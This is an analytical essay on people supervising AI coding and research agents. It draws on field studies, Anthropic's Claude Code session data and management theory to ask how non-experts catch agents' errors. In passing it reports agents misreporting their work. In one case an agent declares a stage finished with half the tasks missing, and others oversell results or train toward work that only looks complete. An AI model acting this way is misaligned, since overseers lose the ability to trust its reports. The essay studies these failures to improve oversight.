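*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) examines errors that happened during real work. It describes three sessions at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in which one scientist directed a team of agents built on Claude Code for more than 50 hours. The team used X-rays to map films of tiny crystals and chose where to measure next based on the results so far. A lead agent delegated work to other agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the measurement points and drew plots. AI models later reviewed the complete record and, for each correction, identified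 who had made the error, who had caught it and who had fixed it.

The lead agent introduced 45% to 61% of the errors, depending on the session, and caught 41% to 48%, including many of its own. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text in the record, but the scientist's catches of other participants' errors made up 18% of all corrections in the first and third sessions and 8% in the second. The lead agent's catches of others' errors made up 18% to 25%.

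The agents tended to find faults in code and logs, while the scientist noticed problems in the plots. In one case the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05-millimetre grid. The program wasn't applying the setting, and another agent fixed the code.

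A supervisor outside the field could have caught that error by comparing the plot with the request. Other errors took more knowledge to catch. For example, the scientist saw that the analysis had assigned crystal orientations where the data had no valid peak. The agents also corrected the scientist, who had given them the wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten.

Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants. Many corrections fixed only a statement, such as a wrong diagnosis, and changed no code. The record covers only one scientist at one instrument. It also contains only errors that somebody corrected, so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Still, it suggests that a person who reads less than the agents do but examines the results directly can find errors the agents overlook.

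### Expertise in 400,000 sessions

The most extensive evidence on expertise comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, rather than in their job, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The model based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user or Claude more often corrected the other.

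Models also judged from the transcript whether each session had succeeded, and success again counted as "verified" only with hard evidence. To make comparisons fairer, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software jobs from others.

Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. The gap was wider in relative terms when a session ran into trouble, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. In those sessions, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also gave up in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for all other users. Anthropic counts a session as given up when the work failed and no code was written.

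Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate users. Among troubled sessions, 60% of those run by novices reached at least partial success, compared with about 80% for intermediate users and for more expert ones. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little.

The division of work in these sessions helps explain why. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An intermediate user knows enough to describe a good result and to notice when something is badly wrong. An expert's further knowledge is often about methods, which the agent mostly chooses anyway. When the first attempt fails, a novice may be able to tell the agent little more than that it failed.

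However, the measurements are circular because the ratings of expertise and success both come from the same transcript. If a session goes smoothly, Claude has little reason to correct the user, so the user may look more expert than they are. The expertise rating also depends partly on whether the user asks Claude to verify the right things, which is itself part of good supervision. The study therefore can't show how much a novice would gain from learning more about the subject.

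Verified success can include silent failures, so if experts mainly prevent errors that leave no sign in the transcript, the study would also miss much of their advantage. This may partly explain the small difference between intermediate users and experts.

### Why experts sometimes miss the same flaw

Ma and colleagues found that experts had little advantage in noticing a hard-to-see flaw, the circular reasoning in the model of employee departures. The researchers watched the 20 professionals work while thinking aloud, and classed eight as experts and 12 as novices based on their own ratings of their data-science experience and skills. The study was not a randomised experiment.

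Six experts and nine novices got as far as training a model. Four of those experts and seven of the novices handed in work with the circular reasoning, and none of the 11 noticed it. The only two participants who recognised or deliberately avoided the problem were data scientists. Two novices who had asked agents to check their own or each other's work produced complete notebooks but missed the flaw.

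Expertise made more difference to what people understood. On questions about what they had built, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero. One had handed the work to three subagents, which took longer than he expected, and he ran out of time before he could review the result, so his knowledge of data science didn't help him. Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although the brief stated that it didn't.

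Participants with higher understanding scores also finished less of their work, completing 30% of the required parts on average, compared with 76% for the others. Two designers handed in everything the brief asked for but couldn't answer any of the questions about it. The half-hour limit forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding, and they might have managed both if they'd had a day. But someone supervising several agents at once faces much the same choice.

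Ma and colleagues also had participants review a flawed notebook without AI. More than half caught most of the errors that were apparent from the text, but nobody caught one error that required comparing a claim with the numbers. In that case, the notebook reported correlations very close to zero, but the text beside them explained what a negative correlation would mean.

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (2025), by Vendraminelli, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, reports a field experiment in Britain at the online trading company IG. Employees planned and wrote articles for the company's website, a job that normally belonged to its web analysts. With generative AI, marketing specialists did both parts about as well as the analysts. Technology specialists, whose own jobs were further from this work, produced plans of similar quality but wrote worse articles. The researchers call this limit the GenAI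 wall. It is similar to the difference between novice and intermediate users in Anthropic's sessions, where only people with related knowledge could make full use of the AI's help.

The studies disagree about how much a supervisor's occupation matters. At IG, the distance between someone's job and the task mattered a great deal. In Anthropic's data on sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups had a success rate within seven percentage points of software workers' rate. One likely reason is that Claude Code users choose their own tasks, while IG's technology specialists had to do whatever the experiment assigned. A lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts, for example, knows what the script should find. A supervisor who picks work close to what she knows is therefore in a better position than one who takes whatever work she is given.

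The studies also differ on how much knowledge is enough. In Anthropic's study, the benefit of expertise plateaus at the intermediate level. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers still found more defects than intermediate ones, though the groups were small. In Ma and colleagues' study, two thirds of the experts who trained a model missed the main flaw. These results are compatible if expertise affects different parts of the job differently. Moderate knowledge may be enough to steer an agent towards something that works, while finding a particular silent error takes knowledge of that kind of error and time to look for it.

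### Misjudging one's own results

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed something. After each task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked them how sure they were that the solution met all the requirements. For 34 of the 43 silent defects that participants failed to fix, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed after participants found out that some of their earlier solutions were wrong, going from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second.

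Participants' answers about how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other answers. The sixteen participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher out of 5 on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on the defects they recognised, 10.8 minutes against 5.8 for those they missed, although some of that time presumably went on the repair. A supervisor could therefore learn more by asking "Did I check this as carefully as I usually do?" than by asking "Am I sure?"

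Trust in AI can raise confidence without improving the work. Ma and colleagues found that participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in their results (a rank correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. Novices also overestimated their involvement. Seven of the 12 had said they would normally play a larger part than they did in the session, and none had said a smaller one. They were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the gap.

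*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places an AI agent in a simulated company for a day and tests whether it handles ordinary office work properly, for instance by getting a manager's approval before making an offer to a customer. To see whether the tasks were fair, the researchers had 54 business and finance professionals take the agent's place for a total of 254 workdays. Working alone, they met 39.6% of the requirements. An AI assistant raised this by about 20 percentage points. The company was new to them and the clock ran eight times faster than normal, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they perform in their own jobs.

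Participants insisted that they had met 79 of the requirements the AI grader had marked as missed. The research team checked the record of what each person had done and found the grader right in 43 cases, partly right in 30 and wrong in 2. In the other 4, the requirement itself was unfair. These results show that an honest memory of having done something is weak evidence of having done it, which is also a problem for a supervisor who signs off a long project from memory. They don't show how often people misjudge their work in general, because people mostly dispute a verdict when they feel sure of themselves.

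### Attention and skill over time

These experiments lasted a few hours at most, but people supervise agents for months, and both their attention and their skills may change.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves a person to step in when it fails. But routine work keeps that person practised and aware of what the system is doing. As the automation improves, the person steps in less often and is less prepared to do so.

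*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this argument to agents. It sums up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and attributes the problem to the design of current products as well as human nature. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, then asks for permission to continue. The habit of approving without reading is called approval fatigue. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop monitoring a system because it has been reliable.

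One of 12 regular AI users interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some users checked less on purpose because the task didn't matter much, which can be sensible. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for instance when they found that an article the AI had cited didn't exist. Experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* also took shortcuts, sometimes treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

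Mitchell and colleagues add that tired supervisors could make the agents worse. If a company counts users' approvals as successes when training its models, careless approvals reward plans and summaries that are easy to skim and sound confident. This resembles Greenblatt's explanation of why agents learn to make their work look finished, except that here the user is the grader. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't measure it in any product.

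Several of the paper's remedies suit a supervisor outside the field. She can write down roughly what she expects before she sees the agent's answer, so that it influences her less. Someone else can plant known errors in the work to test whether she is still paying attention. An organisation can watch for reviews that get shorter while the work gets more complicated, although this means monitoring employees. Another of the paper's suggestions, regular practice without AI, helps only people who already have the skill.

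The cited evidence for skill loss is indirect. It includes reports of declining critical thinking among heavy users of AI, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people get worse at supervising agents. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. In the experiment, frequent users of agents were no worse than others at finding defects. This is evidence against a large and rapid loss of skill, but the experiment compared different people at one moment. Settling the question would require a study that follows the same people over time.

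Mitchell and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still changing. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help but argue that tired or overloaded people won't read them closely. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study supports their reply, since a better organised log saved time and raised confidence without reducing the number of wrong answers people accepted.

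Supervisors who never had the specialist's skill have less to lose and may gain something. Mishra-Sharma picked up physics from his agent's commits, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* got better at finding defects within a single session. These cases suggest that supervision can teach people about the work, at least when they try to understand it or find out what they got wrong.

Following an agent's explanations isn't always enough to learn the concepts. One designer in Ma and colleagues' study spent most of the half hour asking the agent about concepts such as right-censoring, which here means that some employees may leave after the period the data covers. He finished with almost nothing built and couldn't recall the details afterwards. Ma and colleagues note that people typically need several rounds of practice to master a new concept.

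A supervisor can also learn one skill while losing another. After a year of reading his agent's scripts, the accountant may understand some Python. But if he no longer does reconciliations by hand, he may become slower at noticing wrong totals, the skill that made him a good supervisor.

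## Where the comparison with engineering management holds and fails

Managers, like the accountant, have long supervised work they cannot do themselves. A head of engineering who stopped programming ten years ago may be unable to write her team's code, and a hospital director can't perform the surgery the hospital is responsible for. Organisations cope with this, so many people argue that supervising agents is ordinary management with a new kind of staff.

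### The case for the comparison

Osmani (2026), a software engineer who runs between seven and ten coding agents at once, argues in *Your AI coding agents need a manager* that the skills of a good technical lead carry over directly to this work. These skills are writing a clear brief, deciding what to delegate, checking early and arranging regular reports. For example, he suggests telling an agent to stop and say what is blocking it if it hasn't made significant progress in 15 minutes.

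Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reached a similar view after asking a class to create a startup in four days. Most were executive MBA students who also worked as doctors, managers or company leaders, and few had ever programmed. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, he reports that most of their prototypes had a working core feature, and estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier classes had in a semester. He thinks working with agents takes "management 101 skills", such as explaining what you need and designing ways to evaluate it. He also says a film director's shot list or a Marine Corps order works well as a prompt, because it already states the goal, the limits of delegated authority and what "done" looks like.

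In *Why The Best AI Engineers Are Former Managers*, Farmer (2026) describes how the app company Tolan noticed that its former managers gained the most from running agents in parallel. So it created the role of Agent Engineering Manager, who manages no human staff, and it pays people according to how well they manage agents.

The examples of supervising agents mostly involve people who know the work, while the strongest claim is that supervisors can direct agents whose work they couldn't do, as managers already do with specialists. Osmani keeps architecture and other hard decisions for himself. Tolan's interviews test whether candidates can review code and step in by hand, and Farmer thinks the best candidate is a technical lead who still loves programming. Mollick's students couldn't program, but they could tell when a financial model or a medical report was wrong. He says that expertise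 improves instructions, evaluation and feedback.

Mollick also calculates that delegating a seven-hour professional task saves three hours on average if the agent succeeds 72% of the time. The estimate allows an hour for checking the result, based on an OpenAI study in which experts did the checking. But one reader of One Useful Thing, who has run software systems for 20 years, catches errors in software in seconds and finds that evaluation time "balloons" with marketing copy. Another, who has coached managers for more than 17 years, wrote that new managers struggle most with evaluating work they didn't do themselves, and that AI makes this much worse.

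### How organisations control work they don't understand

*A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) begins with a puzzling difference in staffing at a parts distributor. The purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 employees, three of them managers. The warehouses needed about 1,400 people, including 150 managers, to store and ship the items.

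The purchasers didn't have to know how to make the parts efficiently. They asked three or four manufacturers for a price, considered each one's record and chose. Because the manufacturers were competing, the purchasers had much less to evaluate themselves, and the company could sample what arrived. A warehouse foreman had no such shortcut, so he had to watch people work and compare what they did with the rules.

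Ouchi concludes that an organisation can control work by checking how people do it or what they produce. The choice depends on what the organisation knows and what it can measure.

| | It knows how the work is done | It doesn't fully know how the work is done |
|---|---|---|
| **It can measure the result** | Check the work or the result (the Apollo moon programme) | Check the result (a fashion boutique) |
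| **It can't measure the result well** | Check the work (a tin can factory) | Rely on selection and shared norms (a research laboratory) |

In a tin can factory, a supervisor who sees every step done correctly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down the correct steps for choosing next season's dresses, but a boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns. The Apollo programme could have waited to see whether the capsule came back, but a single failure would have been so serious that hundreds of controllers monitored every step instead.

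Ouchi's table describes what an organisation knows, but it also applies to a single supervisor. Mishra-Sharma's cosmology solver belongs with the boutique, because he couldn't judge the methods but could compare the results with CLASS. Schwartz's physics paper is closer to the tin can factory, because he had no reference solution for his new formula but knew how such a calculation should go and could check the steps. If the clinic manager had supervised the same paper, it would have belonged with the research laboratory. A strategy memo that recommends entering the Brazilian market would belong there whoever supervised it, because no set of steps guarantees a good strategy and the results take years to appear.

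The same work can need different controls depending on who supervises it. Learning how the work is done may take years, so a supervisor outside the field is usually better off looking for something she can measure. In mathematics, a formal proof makes this possible.

A laboratory that can measure neither the work nor the result selects people whose long training has taught them the values of their profession. Seminars and publications then reinforce those values. Hospitals do something similar, because medical training certifies a doctor's integrity as well as skill. Ouchi writes that people who cooperate must either trust each other or monitor each other closely.

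Choosing a model is also a form of selection, but the supervisor can see little of what training instilled in it. If Greenblatt is right, training rewards the appearance of success most when graders can't check the work properly, and laboratories depend on trust for that same kind of work. According to Ouchi, control through shared values needs stable membership because people acquire values slowly, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A supervisor who trusts an agent the way laboratories trust researchers is therefore using the arrangement that suits agents least.

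### Supervision that fits the task

Andy Grove, who led the chip maker Intel, gave managers a more practical rule in *High Output Management*. How closely they monitor someone should depend on "his experience with a specific task and his prior performance with it" (quoted in Lighthouse's *The Most Important Management Concept You're Missing*). Grove called this task-relevant maturity, and Osmani repeats the warning not to confuse it with general competence in his notes on Grove.

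This is good advice for supervising agents. A model that writes an impressive legal summary may still get a spreadsheet badly wrong, so a supervisor should keep a separate record for each kind of job. She also needs a fairly long record before she checks less, because ten good jobs in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%.

Grove's advice on what to do at each level is harder to apply. As Pan summarises it in *Task-Relevant Maturity*, someone with low maturity needs exact instructions on what to do, when and how. At the middle level, the manager offers support and reasons things through with the person, and at the highest level she agrees on goals and monitors progress. A supervisor who can't do the work can't provide the exact instructions needed at low maturity, so she has to give the agent an easier task, find a specialist or test the result in some other way.

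Grove also expects maturity to grow with practice. But an agent carries over to its next session only what is recorded in saved files, and a new model may be worse at a particular job even if it is better overall. After each change of model, the supervisor should return to closer monitoring until she has evidence of how well the new model does the job.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

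A supervisor who approves every result may still decide very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a boss and an employee choose among several projects. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the employee with probability e.

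If the boss finds out, she chooses the project that is best for her, worth B. If only the employee finds out, he proposes the one he likes best. On average that project is worth αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B is $100,000, e is 0.9 and α is 0.7. A boss who always finds out what the projects are worth gets $100,000, one who finds out half the time gets $81,500 on average, and one who never does gets $63,000. The last boss can refuse any proposal, but she approves them all because refusing leaves her with nothing and the basic model assumes that any proposal is worth something to her. Her result depends entirely on how capable the employee is and how closely his interests match hers.

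That assumption is wrong for the owner with the foreign supply contract, because a bad review can cost her far more than no review. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case, in which one of the projects would harm the boss. If the boss can verify what the employee shows her, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules that project out. So a supervisor who can't judge a proposal can still refuse it until she gets evidence she can check. For example, the owner might refuse to accept the review, however reassuring the agent's explanation, until the agent quotes the clause on late delivery and a lawyer confirms what it means.

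In the model, each additional agent leaves the supervisor less time to become informed, so E falls and she approves more projects that she would have rejected had she been informed. With human staff, overload also has a benefit. An employee who expects the boss to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so a busy boss gets more initiative from her staff. Aghion and Tirole conclude that in a sense the best organisations always operate with some overload. An agent has no obvious reason to try less hard when it expects its work to be checked, so this argument for leaving staff alone doesn't apply to agents.

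### When only part of the job can be measured

Many firms pay fixed wages even where they could measure output and reward it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argue that they do so because most jobs have several parts, only some of which are easy to measure. In the main version of their model, employees care, apart from pay, only about their total effort and not how it is divided, so a reward for the measured part draws effort away from the rest.

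Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the firm can measure some of the work well. Their main example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics of such schemes expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing because the tests don't cover them. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

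Agents don't receive wages, but a stopping condition can have a similar effect. If the supervisor tells an agent to continue until all the tests pass, she may get a program that passes them but is insecure or impossible to maintain. Leaving out the target would be the nearest thing to a fixed wage, but it wouldn't remove habits the agent acquired in training, and it would make unfinished work harder to detect.

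A more useful conclusion of Holmstrom and Milgrom's is that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", and that firms use them most when performance is hard to assess. A salesperson on commission can have considerable freedom during working hours because the commission gives them a reason to focus on selling, while an official on a fixed wage needs more rules. By the same reasoning, a supervisor can let the agent choose its methods when CLASS will test the result, but should set tighter rules for the strategy memo, such as which sources the agent may use and which assumptions it must list.

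They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A supervisor could have one session write a program and make it pass the tests, and have another session only list every choice that affects the answer. The theory is about people who have limited effort to divide among tasks, so it doesn't show that the split would help agents, but she could easily try it.

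### Do experts lead experts better?

Organisations do better with managers who know the work, though they may get by without them. *A Theory of Expert Leadership* (Goodall, 2012) argues that leaders should have deep knowledge of their organisation's core business as well as management skills. In a set of US hospitals, those with a physician as chief executive had quality scores about 25% higher than the average hospital. In professional basketball, the best players tended to become the more successful coaches.

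*Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) summarises a study of 55 research universities over nine years. How often other researchers had cited a president's work explained 16% of the variation in the university's later performance. Goodall and Pogrebna then examined every Formula One team leader from 1950 to 2011. The most successful leaders were disproportionately former drivers, especially those with long racing careers. A leader's racing experience predicted the team's results better than the current driver's experience did.

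These are correlations, and a hospital that is already excellent may find it easier to attract a distinguished physician. Studies that compare a leader's record with results several years later reduce this problem but don't remove it. The findings also don't show that a leader must be able to do everyone's job. In Formula One, where a team employs around 400 people, former drivers did better as leaders than former engineers, even though a former driver couldn't design an engine or a gearbox. Similarly, a heart surgeon who runs a hospital can't do a neurosurgeon's work. These leaders know from experience what the organisation is trying to achieve and what good work in its main activity looks like, which is closer to the accountant's knowledge than to a Python programmer's.

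Goodall suggests five ways in which expert leaders may improve results. They don't all apply to agents.

| What the expert leader does | Does it apply to agents? |
|---|---|
| Chooses a strategy that fits the core business | Yes, since someone still has to choose worthwhile work |
| Sets high standards, evaluates work and hires good people | Mostly, though hiring becomes a choice among a few models |
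| Earns respect by having done the job well | No |
| Gives skilled staff autonomy and spares them close surveillance | Hardly, since surveillance doesn't hurt an agent's morale |
| Takes a long view because the work itself matters to them | Yes, since this depends on the leader and not the staff |

Some of the benefit of expert leadership comes from how staff feel about their boss. Artz, Goodall and Oswald (2016), in *Boss Competence and Worker Well-being*, found that a boss's technical competence was the strongest predictor of a worker's job satisfaction. If expert leaders succeed mainly because their staff are happier and respect them more, expertise should matter less with agents. But it may matter more if they succeed mainly because they recognise bad work, since a manager of people who isn't an expert can usually ask a deputy who is, while the clinic manager has no head of statistics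 to warn her about the missing patients. The studies don't separate these effects, but the ability to recognise bad work is harder for her to replace.

### Where agents differ from staff

A specialist who gives bad advice can lose a client, a job or a licence. Ouchi points out that even markets depend on such pressure, with the whole community punishing a known cheat, often more severely than the offence deserves. An AI agent has no career to lose, and although its maker has a reputation, one missed clause among millions of jobs will hardly affect it. But career stakes can encourage bad behaviour too. Aghion and Tirole describe an employee who may prefer a project because it shows off his ability, even if another would be better for his boss.

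People oversell their work, as agents do, but over the years a manager learns that one engineer says "nearly done" a month too early and that another complains only when something is seriously wrong. What a supervisor learns about how one model reports problems may not be true of its successor. A professional may also raise a problem because they will have to live with the consequences, and a supervisor can't count on an agent to do the same.

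Managers can often judge a person's ability at difficult tasks from how they do simple ones. An engineer who designs bridges can presumably add up a column of figures, so a wrong total casts doubt on the design too. In agents these abilities are much less closely connected. Claude could do one of Schwartz's cross-checks in about five minutes, but it also called a stage finished when half the tasks were missing. Mollick calls this unevenness the "Jagged Frontier" and says that people can't reliably predict which complex tasks an AI will do well. Polished writing takes a person some care, but it is poor evidence that an agent did the analysis carefully.

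Agents' speed makes supervision harder. The warehouses in Ouchi's example had about one manager for every eight other workers, and those workers could produce only as much as a person can in a day. Osmani writes that agents can "generate low-quality work at high speed" and recommends limiting how many run at once. Skilled supervisors have even more to review. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, each prompt from an expert typically led to about 3,200 words of output, compared with about 600 for a novice.

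Engineers working on different parts of a project will probably make different mistakes, and one may notice another's, whereas copies of the same model may all make the same mistake and then approve it in each other's work. But shared mistakes can also be easier for the supervisor to find. If she discovers that one copy dropped the blank entries from a dataset, she knows what to look for in the other copies' work, while finding one engineer's mistake would teach her little about their colleagues' work.

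Other differences favour the supervisor of agents. A manager knows much of what her staff do only because they tell her, and Aghion and Tirole show that an employee may withhold information if he expects his boss to use it to overrule him. A harness can save every command and file change, including those that make the agent look bad, which is more detail than most managers could recover about an employee's work. The trace may be too long to read, but a monitor can search it, and a specialist can examine it months later.

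Having agents repeat work also takes little time or money. The clinic manager can have three sessions calculate the recovery rate from the raw data and compare their answers, whereas no company has three teams build the same bridge to see whether their designs agree. She can also run an agent on 20 old jobs with known answers before trusting it with a new one. In an afternoon, she gets the sort of record that Grove's manager would need months to build up.

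Finally, she can question an agent as bluntly as she likes. Ouchi warns that explicit monitoring offends people's sense of autonomy, which leaves them less committed and in need of closer supervision. An agent won't resign if she asks it to justify every figure or has a stranger audit its work. She can also ask beginner's questions that a new manager might avoid for fear of looking ignorant. She should still avoid leading questions, and ask "What did you do with the blank entries?" rather than "You did include the blank entries, didn't you?"

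### How well managers do with agents

In Anthropic's study, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above people in software jobs. Anthropic suggests that management skills may carry over to directing an agent. It also suggests that managers may be more likely to tell the agent when they have got what they asked for, which can count as evidence of success.

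A comparison that counted only passing tests and saved changes would help decide between these explanations. Some of the managers may know a lot about software, because the official US classification that Anthropic used puts people who manage engineers and computer systems in the management group. The gap is also small. The result is compatible with managers having a useful skill, but it doesn't show that they can supervise work they don't understand.

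### Who answers for the work

If a bridge fails, the engineer who approved the design shares responsibility with the manager who commissioned it, but no specialist shares responsibility for an agent's failed work unless the supervisor has brought one in.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires authors to show that they understand what they submit. For the 2027 conference, every paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The programme committee's reason, given in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, and so may reviewers. For the 2026 conference, STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, partly to help them find technical mistakes before the deadline.

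The video tests whether an author understands the proof, not whether the proof is correct. Someone could clearly explain a proof that contains an error, or rehearse a script that an agent wrote. An author who couldn't explain a proof would need a coauthor who could before submitting it to STOC, even if Lean had fully checked it.

Supervisors in other fields could use the same exercise before they sign anything. The clinic manager wouldn't need to explain the statistical software, but she would have to say how many patients the 90% covers and what happened to the others. If she couldn't, she would know she wasn't ready to report the figure. This is more than organisations normally ask of managers. A hospital director can refer a question about an operation to the surgeon, but an author at STOC can't refer a question about the proof to the agent.
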